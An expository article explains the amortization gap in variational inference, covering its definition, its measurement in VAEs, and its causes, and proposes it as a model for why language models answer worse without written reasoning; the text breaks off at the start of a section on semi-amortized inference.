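# The amortization gap as a model of what a neural network's single pass misses

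## What is amortized inference, and why compare a forward pass to it?

Amortized inference is a machine learning method for reaching probabilistic conclusions quickly. Engineers train one function in advance to map any input straight to an approximate answer, so that new inputs don't each need a separate search. The name comes from accounting, where a firm amortizes a large cost by spreading it over many years. Amortized inference similarly spreads the computation used in training over every later use of the function. A function that has to handle every input tends to be less accurate on a given input than a search devoted to that input alone. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the amortization gap.

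Large language models have a shortfall that looks similar. They often get a question wrong when they have to answer at once, but get it right after writing out some reasoning. Several researchers have suggested that this is the same phenomenon, or a closely related one, with the immediate answer as the quick approximation and the reasoning as the search.

### Inferring an illness from a symptom

A doctor sees a patient with a high fever. The fever is visible and the illness behind it is not. Statisticians call such a hidden cause a latent variable and write it z, with x for the observation. Suppose that only two illnesses are possible, that 90% of patients have a cold and 10% have flu, and that fever comes with 10% of colds and 90% of flu cases. Then 9 patients in every 100 have a cold with fever, and 9 have flu with fever. Among feverish patients the odds are even. This 50/50 split is the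 posterior, the probability of each illness given the symptom. Kim, Wiseman and Rush (2018), in *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language*, give the general calculation, which is Bayes's rule:

p(z | x) = p(z) p(x | z) / p(x)

The denominator p(x) is the overall probability of the observation, which is the sum of the numerator over every possible illness. In the example, it is 0.18.

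The sum is easy with two illnesses, but with forty conditions, each present or absent, it covers more than a trillion combinations. When the latent variable is continuous, the sum becomes an integral, which Kim and colleagues note is in general intractable.

Variational inference replaces the sum with a search. One picks a manageable set of candidate distributions, the variational family, and looks for the member q that lies closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

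KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) log [ q(z) / p(z | x) ]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. If a hurried doctor puts 80% on a cold and 20% on flu, the divergence from the true 50/50 posterior is 0.193, using natural logarithms.

There is an obvious snag, which is that the formula contains the very posterior that nobody can compute. An identity gets round it. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, start from it:

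log p(x) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ p), where ELBO(q) is the average, under q, of log p(x, z) − log q(z)

ELBO stands for evidence lower bound. Computing it requires only p(x, z), the probability of illness and symptom together, which is easy to get by multiplying how common the illness is by how often it causes the symptom. The left-hand side, log p(x), does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. In the example, log p(x) is −1.715. The hurried doctor's ELBO is −1.908, which is lower by 0.193, the divergence found above. Changing q to 50/50 raises the ELBO to −1.715, which equals log p(x) and is the highest value it can reach.

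### One search per patient, or one function for all

A clinic with a hundred thousand patients could run that search once for each patient, adjusting a separate q each time until the ELBO stopped rising. This method, called per-instance optimization, is thorough but slow, and nothing learned on one patient helps with the next.

The alternative is to train a neural network that takes the symptoms and outputs q directly. Kingma and Welling call this network an encoder, or recognition model. They pair it with a decoder, a second network that runs the other way and gives the probability of the observation for a given value of z. The pair is a variational autoencoder. In the standard version the encoder reads an input and outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve for each hidden quantity, the program draws a sample from those curves, and the decoder scores how probable the original input is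 given the sample. That score, together with a penalty for straying from the prior, estimates the ELBO, and gradient steps then adjust both networks to raise it. The training target is the total over the whole dataset:

choose the encoder's weights φ to maximize Σ ELBO(q_φ(z | xᵢ)) over all inputs xᵢ

Per-instance optimization chooses q separately for each patient. The encoder uses a single set of weights φ for all patients, and a few patients with unusual presentations hardly change the total objective used to train it.

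Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), in *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models*, developed much the same construction at the same time and described it as a form of amortized inference. They list speed as a benefit, since a new input needs one pass through the recognition model and no iteration. They also report that unless they added noise during training, the recognition model gave inaccurate inferences for data it had not seen. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, attribute the amortization gap to this kind of direct mapping from input to estimate, whose outputs fall short of fully optimized estimates.

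### What a language model does before it answers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one forward pass, the network turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, sends the lists through a fixed stack of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Each layer can mix information from earlier tokens into later ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, and the larger Qwen-2.5-32B has 64. The number of layers in a model is the same for hard and easy questions.

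One pass yields one token. The program appends that token to the text and runs the network again on the longer input. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) formalizes this as a series of functions, one for each input length, each taking the text so far and returning the next token. A short answer therefore rarely takes just one pass. If a model's vocabulary splits "1764" into two tokens, the answer takes two passes, and the second can read the "17" that the first produced. Kurtulush (2026) states in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that m tokens of output take m passes in sequence. By a single pass, researchers usually mean that the model answers at once, without first writing intermediate steps.

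In extended reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model first generates intermediate text r and then produces the answer y from both the question x and r, so the answer's distribution is P(y | x, r) rather than P(y | x). In current reasoning models, r can run to thousands of tokens, according to *Memory Augmentation Unlocks Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026). Each token requires another pass through the whole network and becomes input to the passes that follow.

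How much written reasoning helps depends heavily on the question. Kurtulush tested three open models from 2024, first prompting them for a direct answer with a cap of 32 to 256 tokens depending on the task, then allowing written reasoning with a cap of 2,048. Qwen-2.5-32B rose from 39.9% to 93.8% correct on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, it barely changed, going from 94.5% to 95.2%, although those questions may have been in the models' training data. With written reasoning, the 7B model's score on a Python programming test fell from 74.4% to 45.7%. Kurtulush attributes the arithmetic gains to the problems needing more sequential steps than a fixed stack of layers can carry out. This explanation is a rival to the amortization account, or perhaps part of it, and does not involve encoders.

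### The proposal

In this comparison, the prompt corresponds to the symptoms, and the distribution over answers that the network produces in a single pass corresponds to the encoder's output. Pretraining on a large body of text corresponds to training the encoder. Writing out the reasoning is like going back to one patient and adjusting q until it fits that patient.

The comparison makes a claim about where the error lies. In the clinic example, the model of illnesses and symptoms determines the correct posterior, whether or not anyone computes it. An encoder that outputs 80/20 when the posterior is 50/50 gives a poor result for that input, but it may not be missing any facts about colds, flu or fever. If a language model's mistakes in a single forward pass are of the same kind, the model already contains what it needs to answer correctly but needs more computation on the particular input.

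The analogy is imperfect. A search over q uses the ELBO to determine which changes are improvements, but a model writing out its reasoning has no such score. Whether its reasoning behaves like optimization at all is an empirical question.

### Where the comparison came from

Amortized inference was linked to human thought early on. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) used the term for algorithms that do computation upfront so that later queries to a probabilistic model run fast. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (Ritchie, Horsfall and Goodman) describes the strategy as learning from past inferences so that future ones run faster. *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning* (Gershman and Goodman, 2014) argued that people do something similar, rather than using a "memoryless" algorithm that works through every question from scratch,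 even one it has already answered. The paper illustrates this with a well-known blotchy picture of a Dalmatian. Most people struggle to make out the dog the first time but see it instantly afterward, so the visual system cannot be repeating the whole inference at each viewing.

They also ran two experiments. In the first, 146 people saw a military chain of command whose officers an enemy was trying to bribe. The general would defect with probability 0.5, and every other officer with probability 0.7 if their superior defected and 0.3 if not. One question was about a middle-ranking officer, given what two subordinates had done. A harder question was about the general, and people could answer it by reusing their answer to the easier one. When the easier question came first, people's answers to it predicted their answers to the harder one (a correlation of 0.28). When it came later, they did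 not (−0.11). In the second experiment, people had to answer quickly, and they got faster on the harder question only when the easier one had come first. The effects are modest and the differences between the two orders are only just statistically significant, but the results are in the same direction.

Gershman and Goodman use "amortized inference" to describe a person storing a finished answer and reusing it in a later problem. Rezende and colleagues cite them for the term but apply it to a trained function that outputs answers for new inputs. The comparison with language models needs the second sense, since a model constantly receives new questions. The first sense, reusing remembered results, persists to some extent in the later literature.

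Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, broadened the idea into a distinction between two kinds of optimization. Direct optimization computes a response to each situation as it arises, as a chess program does when it searches through possible moves. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from problems to solutions from a dataset of both, then applies it to new problems. The two differ most clearly with unlimited computing power, when the direct optimizer finds the best solution and the amortized one arrives at the best possible model of the solutions in its data. By this definition, nearly all supervised learning is amortized, including a language model's forward pass. Millidge treats chain-of-thought prompting as a way of getting a very basic form of direct optimization from the same network.

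Psychologists' distinction between a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2 also encourages the comparison. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) defines amortization as learning System 1 shortcuts that approximate what System 2 would have concluded. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) places the forward pass on the fast side and chain of thought on the slow side, but cautions that how a system infers is separate from how it learned. A network can answer quickly even if its training never compressed any slow reasoning. An encoder is trained to maximize the same ELBO that the slow search would maximize, but nothing guarantees a similar link between a language model's quick answers and the ones it reaches by reasoning slowly.

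Recent work on language models uses the word "amortized" even more loosely. *Sleep-time Compute* (2025) examines whether a model can save computation by processing a document before any questions about it arrive, which spreads the work over all the questions that follow. In *Reason Wide, Not Deep*, Singh, Gautam and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent read the logs of 35 to 50 past tasks and write about a page of rules, which they put into the prompt of a model with its reasoning mode off. On simulated telecom support calls, GPT-5.4-mini succeeded 19% of the time without reasoning, 33% with the rules and 45% with reasoning. The rules recovered about half the difference, and Singh and colleagues interpret the rest as the part that requires thinking about the individual case. This is a neat way to save computation, but it stores the amortized reasoning in a text file and leaves the network's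 weights unchanged.

Adam Shai, a co-founder of the research group Simplex, comes closest to the proposal itself in an informal post, *Some personal reflections on the last year, and some thoughts for next*. Shai suggests that chain of thought is a kind of "un-amortization", in which the model works through the steps from question to answer that ordinary training skips. Shai was unsure whether this was a fair use of the concept, and a reply objected that training on question–answer pairs sounds like plain supervised learning. The objection has force, because if amortization means only that, every image classifier is amortized too, and calling its mistakes an amortization gap doesn't explain them.

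DatologyAI (2026), in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, is the most candid about using the term as an analogy. The company trained vision-language models on concise data so that they would answer in fewer tokens. It describes the forward pass as a cached approximation of deliberation that took place during training, and computation at answering time as "un-amortized inference". A footnote acknowledges that amortized inference has a precise technical meaning which the work does not meet: "the analogy is to the direction of the work, not the formalism." The analogy is probably enough for an argument about token use, but not for a claim about why a model's first answer is wrong, because the amortization gap in the strict sense is a number. Computing it requires a stated objective and the best score that any permitted answer could reach on that input.

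## How is the amortization gap defined and measured?

Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018) introduced the definition of the amortization gap that later work builds on in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*. They wanted to know why the ELBO of a variational autoencoder falls short of log p(x). The variational family might contain nothing that matches the posterior, or it might contain a good match that the encoder fails to output. The definition separates these two failures, which need different fixes.

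### Splitting the shortfall

Let q now stand for the encoder's output on one input x, and p for the posterior. By the identity behind variational inference, the total shortfall, which Cremer and colleagues call the inference gap, is the divergence between the two:

log p(x) − ELBO(q) = KL(q ‖ p)

Let q* be the member of the variational family with the highest ELBO for this particular x. A perfect per-instance optimization would find it. Subtracting ELBO(q*) and adding it back leaves the total unchanged but breaks it into two parts:

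log p(x) − ELBO(q) = [log p(x) − ELBO(q*)] + [ELBO(q*) − ELBO(q)]

The first bracket is the approximation gap and the second is the amortization gap. Since the identity holds for q* too, the approximation gap equals KL(q* ‖ p), and the amortization gap equals KL(q ‖ p) − KL(q* ‖ p). The amortization gap therefore measures the difference in score between q and q*, not how closely they resemble each other. If an encoder outputs a q quite unlike q* but the two score equally well, the amortization gap is zero.

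Neither the approximation gap nor the amortization gap can be negative. The approximation gap is a KL divergence, which is never below zero. The amortization gap can't be negative because q* has the best score in the family by definition, and the encoder's output q belongs to the same family. *Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* (2021) writes this as an inequality, KL(q ‖ p) ≥ KL(q* ‖ p). The inequality is guaranteed only if q* is the true optimum. If a search for q* stops too early, part of the amortization gap is counted as approximation gap, and a bad enough search would even give a negative estimate of the amortization gap.

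In the clinic example, the family contained every split between cold and flu, so the approximation gap was zero. If a trained encoder had output the hurried doctor's 80/20, its whole loss of 0.193 nats would have been amortization gap. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

The amortization gap is defined and measured relative to the model's own posterior. If the clinic's model has the wrong figure for how often flu causes fever, an encoder that reproduces that model's posterior exactly still gives patients the wrong odds, even though its amortization gap is zero.

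The 2018 definition compares the encoder as trained with the best member of the family, so it combines two losses that *From the ELBO to Maximum Likelihood* (2026) separates. The 2026 paper keeps the name "amortization gap" for the loss that remains under the best possible setting of the encoder's weights, and uses "optimization gap" for the additional loss when training does not reach that setting. The distinction matters when deciding whether to train for longer, because that can close only the optimization gap.

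### Two examples with exact answers

Suppose z follows a standard bell curve, N(0, 1), and x is z plus noise, so that x follows N(z, 1) given z. The posterior is then N(x/2, 1/2). For x = 1, the posterior mean is 0.5, because the prior pulls the estimate halfway back to zero. If the variational family is all Gaussians, it contains the posterior for every x, so the approximation gap is always zero.

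Now take an encoder that always outputs the correct variance, 1/2, and the correct mean, x/2, except that its mean cannot rise above 1. Young (2026), in *Three Costs of Amortizing Gaussian Process Inference with Neural Processes*, gives the formula for the divergence between two one-dimensional Gaussians. When the variances are equal, it reduces to:

KL = (difference in means)² / (2 × variance)

At x = 1 the encoder outputs the correct mean, 0.5, so the loss is zero. At x = 4 the correct mean is 2 but the encoder outputs 1, so the loss is 1² / (2 × 1/2) = 1 nat. This is the difference between log p(4), −5.27, and the encoder's ELBO, −6.27.

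Under the model, x exceeds 2, where the ceiling starts to matter, only about 8% of the time, and it exceeds 4 about once in 430 draws. The mean amortization gap over all inputs is therefore only 0.014 nats, so training on the total score does little to correct the gap at large x.

The other example has an approximation gap instead. Let the posterior cover two quantities, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.8 between them, and let the family contain only independent Gaussians. On a plot, the posterior is a narrow ellipse along the diagonal, and the family can offer only ellipses that line up with the axes. If q has the right means and gives both quantities the variance v, then:

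KL(q ‖ p) = v/0.36 − 1 − log v + ½ log 0.36

The divergence is lowest at v = 0.36 (1 − 0.8²), where it is −½ log 0.36, or about 0.51 nats. An encoder that outputs v = 0.36 has no amortization gap, but it is still 0.51 nats from the posterior, and searching further within the family would not reduce that distance.

An encoder that outputs v = 1 does worse. Its total gap is 1.27 nats, made up of an approximation gap of 0.51 and an amortization gap of 0.76. Although 1 is the true variance of each quantity taken alone, two independent Gaussians that wide put a lot of probability in corners where the posterior has almost none, and this direction of the KL divergence penalizes that heavily.

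### Measuring the gap on images

Real variational autoencoders have no such formulas, so Cremer and colleagues had to estimate each term. The encoder's own ELBO is easy to estimate. They drew 5,000 samples from the encoder's output distribution for an image and averaged their scores.

To estimate ELBO(q*), they ran a separate search for every image, starting from the mean and variance of the prior and adjusting both by gradient steps. After every 100 steps they compared the average score with the best so far, and they stopped after ten comparisons in a row without improvement. Because this was too slow for whole datasets, they used 1,000 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), and 100 from "3-bit CIFAR", small color photographs in which they had reduced each color channel of each pixel to on or off.

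They estimated log p(x), the hardest term, with annealed importance sampling. The method draws samples from the prior and moves them toward the posterior through 10,000 intermediate distributions. Each sample carries a weight that is updated at every step, and the average weight estimates p(x). The logarithm of that average tends to be too low. They also computed a simpler importance-sampling estimate, which tends to be too low as well, so they used the higher of the two.

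As a check, they also ran the procedure backward on images simulated from the model, which gives an upper bound on log p(x). The upper and lower bounds were within 0.1 nat of each other for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and within 1 nat for 3-bit CIFAR. Any remaining error in the estimate of log p(x) affects only the approximation gap, because the amortization gap does not include log p(x).

For models with Gaussian encoders, the averages per image, in nats, were:

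| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 3-bit CIFAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated log p(x) | −89.80 | −97.47 | −816.90 |
| ELBO of the best Gaussian for each image | −91.23 | −100.53 | −831.65 |
| ELBO of the encoder's output | −92.57 | −104.75 | −869.12 |
| Approximation gap | 1.43 | 3.06 | 14.75 |
| Amortization gap | 1.34 | 4.22 | 37.47 |

The amortization gap makes up 48% of the total inference gap on MNIST, 58% on Fashion-MNIST and 72% on 3-bit CIFAR. Researchers had put a lot of work into richer variational families, but these results suggested that the encoder was often the bigger problem, at least on harder data. The trend covers only three datasets, and the result for one of them is based on 100 images. Still, the differences on the two harder datasets are large compared with the error in the bounds.

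The encoder had seen all of these images many times in training and still did not output the best Gaussian for them, so the failure cannot be due to unfamiliar inputs. In a small model with a two-dimensional z, Cremer and colleagues could plot the encoder's Gaussian against the posterior. For one digit, the two hardly overlapped. For another, the posterior had two separate peaks, which no single Gaussian can match.

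### Larger encoders and richer families

Enlarging the encoder from 200 to 500 hidden units per layer reduced the amortization gap from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST, as expected if the smaller encoder was too weak. The approximation gap did not fall, and on Fashion-MNIST it rose from 3.06 to 3.65. The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of encoder size, because each encoder was trained with a new decoder, and a different decoder means different posteriors to match.

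In another experiment, Cremer and colleagues avoided that problem by training a model on MNIST, discarding its encoder, freezing the decoder and training new encoders for it. All the new encoders therefore approximated the same posteriors. They were deliberately weak, with no hidden layers, so each was a linear function of the pixels. With a Gaussian family, the amortization gap was 43.22 nats.

Cremer and colleagues then gave the same kind of linear encoder a normalizing flow, which passes samples from a simple distribution through a series of invertible functions to produce a more complicated distribution. The amortization gap fell to 12.86 nats. The approximation gap, which a flow is meant to reduce, fell from 1.91 to 0.43. The flow therefore reduced the amortization gap by about twenty times as much as the approximation gap. They suggest this happened because the flow's functions are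 themselves neural networks, whose parameters act as extra encoder capacity. Some published gains from richer families of distributions may have arisen in the same way, without anyone measuring the two gaps separately.

### The decoder adapts to the encoder

The approximation gaps in the table look small for such a crude family. One reason is that the decoder learns alongside the encoder and can learn to have posteriors that the family fits.

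Cremer and colleagues trained one model on MNIST with a Gaussian encoder and another with a flow-based family. In the Gaussian-trained model, the best Gaussian for each image came within 1.43 nats of log p(x). In the flow-trained model, the best Gaussian fell short by 24.60 nats, while the best member of the flow-based family fell short by only 1.44. The digits were the same, so the first model's posteriors are roughly Gaussian because of how it was trained. More powerful decoders adapted better, reducing the approximation gap from 3.90 nats with no hidden layers to 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four.

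The amortization gap came out larger partly because joint training had already removed much of the approximation gap. Joint training also means that a small gap doesn't always indicate a better model, since the model may just be easier to do inference in. On Fashion-MNIST, leaving out a warm-up schedule that changes how heavily the spread of q counts early in training reduced the total inference gap from 7.28 to 4.34 nats, but the estimated log p(x) also fell, from −97.47 to −102.56, so the model fit the data worse.

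Shu, Bui and colleagues (2019), in *Training Variational Autoencoders with Buffered Stochastic Variational Inference*, found a more extreme case. They compared ordinary training with a method that uses gradient steps to refine the encoder's output on each image before updating the decoder. On grayscale photographs of house numbers, training with refinement raised the estimated log-likelihood of held-out images from about −2,203 to −2,074. The ordinary model barely used z. Its best-fitting posteriors differed from the prior by 0.40 nats on average, compared with 45 nats for the model trained with refinement.

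When z carries almost no information, an encoder can't get much wrong, so the amortization gap of a finished model can greatly understate how much amortization harmed training. The harm also varies by dataset. In the same experiments, refining the encoder's output made little difference on handwritten characters after the first 5,000 training steps, but on house numbers and clothing it mattered more as training went on.

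### Images the encoder has not seen

Cremer and colleagues also tracked both gaps during training, using small samples of training and validation images from Fashion-MNIST. The approximation gap was about the same on the two sets of images, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model they tried. A model with a larger encoder ended training with roughly the same validation log p(x) as a model with a flow but a clearly lower validation ELBO, so the benefit of the extra capacity on training images did not carry over well to validation images. In an extreme case, they trained on only 1,000 digits. The inference gap on those digits became very small, even with a Gaussian family, while the score on test digits got worse.

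*Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) accordingly argues for holding the encoder's capacity down, the opposite of the remedy that the training-set numbers suggest.

Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, measured how much of a model's overfitting came from the encoder. They took a model whose test score worsened as training continued, froze the decoder and retrained the encoder on the test images. With the new encoder, the test score stayed almost flat over 1,000 passes through the training data. Although nobody would retrain on test images in practice, the result is convincing evidence that nearly all of the overfitting came from the encoder.

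They then tried a practical fix, training the encoder on an even mixture of real images and images generated by the model's own decoder. On black-and-white MNIST, this lowered the test score from 0.200 to 0.187 bits per pixel, where lower is better. This reduction is about 7 nats per image, several times the 1.34 nats that Cremer and colleagues measured on training digits, although the networks and training lengths differ.

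Papers use the term "amortization gap" inconsistently. Zhang and colleagues use it only for a loss that also occurs on training images, and have a separate name for the encoder's failure to generalize. In *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) compute the gap on test images, so their measure includes both losses. This gap was smaller on CIFAR-10 photographs when they trained on samples from a diffusion model, a separate image generator, instead of the original images. A generated set about ten times the size of the original gave nearly the full improvement in test ELBO. Comparing published gaps therefore requires checking whether each was computed on training or test images.

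Zhang and colleagues also measured how per-instance optimization affects file size and compression time when the model is used to compress files, where a higher ELBO means a smaller file. Seven gradient steps per MNIST image reduced the average size from 0.185 to 0.179 bits per pixel and more than doubled the compression time. On CIFAR-10, eight steps reduced the average size from 4.602 to 4.585 and increased the compression time by 46%.

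### Measurements since 2024

Young measured the gap in a setting that requires no estimate of log p(x). The encoder is part of a neural process, a network that predicts a function from a set of data points. Young kept the decoder simple enough for the posterior to be exactly Gaussian, so the approximation gap is zero and any remaining gap is the amortization gap. For an idealized encoder that summarizes the data points by averaging their features, the gap was 0.0082 nats with 50 points and 0.0014 with 500. When the encoder averaged products of features instead, the gap was 0.0016 nats with 50 points and 0.000028 with 500.

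A small example shows where the loss comes from. Measurements at positions 0.10 and 0.90 have an average feature of zero, and so do measurements at 0.45 and 0.55. The correct posterior variance is 0.30 for the first pair and 0.94 for the second, because spread-out points are more informative. An encoder that receives only the average must give the same answer for both pairs, so it loses 0.10 nats on average.

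*Instance-Adaptive Parametrization for Amortized Variational Inference* (Pollastro, Apicella and colleagues, 2026) adds a second network that adjusts the encoder's weights for each input. Inference still takes a single forward pass, with no search. This method reduced the amortization gap on synthetic data with known posteriors and improved the held-out ELBO on standard image sets. A measured gap is therefore specific to one encoder and does not show the limit of what a single pass could achieve.

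Most of these studies report scores in nats and do not show whether closing the gap makes the answers better. *ELPAC* (2026) offers evidence from a model that assigns patients to a subtype and a stage of progression. Refining the encoder's output with up to 50 optimization steps on each subject's own data, without labels, improved the objective and made the staging of held-out subjects more accurate, but the subtype assignments stayed about the same. The encoder had apparently been good enough for subtype but not for stage, a difference that a single number for the gap would not show.

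Other recent work uses a broader definition. *CogFormer* (2026) describes networks that each do inference for a whole range of statistical models, with errors within about 15% of those of a baseline built for a single posterior. It calls this loss of accuracy an amortization gap, and more simulated training data reduced it. But it measures the gap against a more specialized method rather than against the best achievable answer for each input.

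O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, use a definition closer to the original. Sparse autoencoders are networks that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into interpretable features. They have no posterior or ELBO, but the amortization gap still has a clear meaning because their stated objective, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty for using many features, can be optimized separately for each input. O'Neill and colleagues prove that the standard encoder cannot reduce the gap to zero, whereas Margossian and Blei (2023), in *Amortized Variational Inference*, prove that an encoder can do so in some simple hierarchical models.

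## What causes an amortization gap, and when can no encoder close it?

An encoder can fall short of the best answer for four reasons, and each needs a different repair. In the clinic, the encoder might not receive a lab result on which the diagnosis depends. It might be too simple a function, for instance one that adds up a score for each symptom when the diagnosis depends on how two symptoms combine. It might be capable of the right answers, but training stopped too early or settled on poor weights. Or it might do well on the patients in its training records but badly on new ones.

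A larger network can fix a function that is too simple, and longer training or a new random start can fix poor weights. Better performance on new patients usually takes more or different training data. None of these changes helps an encoder that lacks the lab result. Cremer and colleagues' definition combines all these losses into one number, so measuring the gap doesn't identify its cause.

### One function through every point

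Margossian and Blei ask when a single function can match per-instance optimization exactly. Let λ stand for the numbers that specify q, such as a mean and a variance, and let λₙ* be the best setting for input xₙ, found by a separate search. An encoder f has no amortization gap on a dataset if

f(xₙ) = λₙ* for every n

To close the amortization gap, an encoder must map every input to its best settings. This is called the amortization interpolation problem because it is like drawing one curve through a set of points. If two inputs are identical but their best settings differ, the problem has no solution, since a function always returns the same output for the same input. Even when a solution exists, the network may be too small to represent it, or training may not find it.

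Whether such conflicts arise depends on the probabilistic model. Margossian and Blei prove that they cannot arise in a simple hierarchical model, where each hidden zₙ produces its own observation xₙ, and only a set of shared unknowns θ links the cases:

p(θ, z, x) = p(θ) × the product over n of p(zₙ | θ) p(xₙ | zₙ, θ)

In the clinic, zₙ is one patient's illness, xₙ is that patient's symptoms, and θ might be how common flu is this winter. The proof starts from a standard result for families that treat the hidden quantities as independent. To get the best q for one quantity, average log p(θ, z, x) over the best q's of all the others, then exponentiate. Only two terms of that log-probability involve zₙ, so

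q*(zₙ) ∝ exp{ average over q*(θ) of [log p(zₙ | θ) + log p(xₙ | zₙ, θ)] }

The distribution q*(θ) depends on the whole dataset but is the same for every patient. Patients' best answers can therefore differ only through xₙ, so patients with identical symptoms have identical best answers.

One of their examples has an exact solution. Each xₙ equals θ + τzₙ plus noise of variance σ², each zₙ follows N(0, 1), and nothing is known about θ beforehand. If x̄ is the average of all the observations, the best mean for zₙ is

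τ(xₙ − x̄) / (σ² + τ²)

and the best variance is the same for every n. A straight line and one constant, three learned numbers in all, therefore close the gap for any number of observations. The right answer for each case depends on all the other cases through x̄, yet the encoder doesn't need them as input, because training stores x̄ in the intercept of the line. The stored value is right only for that dataset.

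### Two time series that break the rule

The theorem's converse also holds: only the pattern of dependence in a simple hierarchical model guarantees a solution whatever the particular distributions are. Margossian and Blei use two time series to illustrate what goes wrong in other models.

In the saw series, each hidden zₙ depends on the previous observation, xₙ₋₁. In a simplified version, zₙ follows N(xₙ₋₁, 1) and xₙ follows N(zₙ, 1), so the posterior mean is halfway between xₙ₋₁ and xₙ, and the variance is 1/2. If xₙ is 1, the posterior mean is 1 when xₙ₋₁ is 1 and 3 when xₙ₋₁ is 5. If the two cases are equally common, the best mean an encoder can output from xₙ alone is 2, which loses 1 nat each time. An encoder that also receives xₙ₋₁ can output the correct mean in both cases.

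In a hidden Markov model, each hidden state depends on the one before it, so every observation affects the estimate of every hidden state, strongly for near ones and weakly for distant ones. Margossian and Blei state that for some of these models, no encoder that receives only part of the series can close the gap. Their worked example contains an algebra error, and under the flat prior it assumes for the starting state, the best means for the hidden states are actually equal. Fixing the starting state at zero repairs the example. Suppose each state is the previous one plus standard normal noise, each observation is the current state plus standard normal noise, and every observation happens to be 1. In a long series, the best means are 0.618, 0.854, 0.944, approaching 1 as the influence of the starting state fades. But all stretches of data of equal length are identical, so an encoder that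 receives one stretch at a time cannot determine which mean to output.

The loss in this example is tiny. An encoder that output 1 at every step would lose a total of about 0.19 nats from errors in its means, however long the series was. The theorem rules out an exact match but doesn't quantify the error of the best approximation. Giving the encoder the whole series would close the gap, but as Margossian and Blei point out, amortized inference then reduces to per-instance fitting.

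### How large the network has to be

Margossian and Blei also compared encoders of various sizes with per-instance fitting, running each setup ten times from different random starts. In the straight-line example, with 10,000 observations, a linear encoder reached the same ELBO as 10,000 separate fits in roughly a tenth of the time. In a nonlinear variant, an encoder with two hidden layers of four units each was enough. Some encoder runs on the nonlinear variant still hadn't converged after 20,000 steps, while per-instance fitting was robust to the starting point. Those failures were due to poor weights, since other runs reached a suitable function.

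After 5,000 passes through 10,000 Fashion-MNIST images, encoders with layers of 64 or more units matched the ELBO of per-instance fitting. They needed a third to half as many steps, but each step took longer, so they took about 25% less time overall.

Cremer and colleagues measured a gap of 4.22 nats on Fashion-MNIST with layers of 200 units, which seems to clash with this result, but they made a different comparison. They took one trained decoder and searched on each image until the score stopped improving. Margossian and Blei trained a separate model with each method for a fixed number of passes, and they say they cannot guarantee that any model converged. Their encoder matched the score that per-instance fitting reached in that number of passes, which may be well short of the best possible score.

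The result is clearest for the saw series. An encoder with layers of four units matched per-instance fitting when it received both xₙ₋₁ and xₙ, but even one with layers of 20 units fell short when it received only xₙ.

### Cases that look alike to the encoder

*Mind the Gap when Conditioning Amortised Inference in Sequential Latent-Variable Models* examines the same failure in neural sequence models and calls the loss the conditioning gap. Designers often give the encoder only the observations up to the present, to save computation or because the system has to run live. The correct posterior for the present state usually depends on later observations too, but the encoder must give the same posterior for all sequences that are identical up to the present, even if they differ later.

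The shared answer that training favors is a strange one. Suppose an encoder receives a patient's symptoms but not a lab result. Half the patients with these symptoms have a result that makes flu 99% likely, and the other half have one that leaves it at 50%. A doctor who knew only the symptoms should put flu at 74.5%, the average. The encoder with the highest average ELBO puts it at 91%. The general formula is

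shared answer ∝ exp{ average over the missing information of log p(z | everything) }

Averaging logarithms amounts to multiplying the posteriors together, so a single posterior that gives an outcome a very low probability can make that outcome very unlikely in the shared answer. Here, the shared answer shifts toward flu because some patients have a result that makes a cold very unlikely. The loss averages 0.26 nats per patient. Extra capacity cannot reduce it, because 91% is already the best answer that the two groups can share.

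The amortization gap also makes the decoder worse. In the paper's smallest example, z follows N(0, 1), x is az plus noise of variance 0.1, and the data follow N(0, 1), so the right value of a is about 0.95. If the encoder never receives x, all inputs share one q. At the right value of a, the best shared q is centered on zero and as narrow as each true posterior (the paper's formula makes it narrower because of an arithmetic slip). The resulting gap averages 4.5 nats. Training can remove this gap by setting a to zero, so that z has no effect on x. This raises the ELBO by 1.15 nats, even though the model then fits the data 3.35 nats worse.

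In one experiment, a model received handwritten digits one row of pixels at a time. The top rows of a 3, an 8, a 9 and a 0 can look much the same. The average lower bound on the log-likelihood was −98.99 nats when the encoder received only the rows so far, and −88.45 when it received the whole image. The model trained with partial information also generated most digits at the wrong frequencies.

By contrast, on traffic speeds near Seattle, an encoder that received future observations only when estimating the first state did as well on test data as one that always received the full day. The conditioning gap vanishes when the missing observations add no information about the hidden state. This happens if each state is fully determined by the previous one, or if the current observation already reveals the state. The paper conjectures that standard test problems contain too many such cases, which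 would explain why several earlier studies found little benefit in giving the encoder all the observations.

### Starting from the encoder's answer and searching on

The most direct remedy is to use the encoder's output as the starting point for a search, a method called semi-amortized inference. For each training input x:

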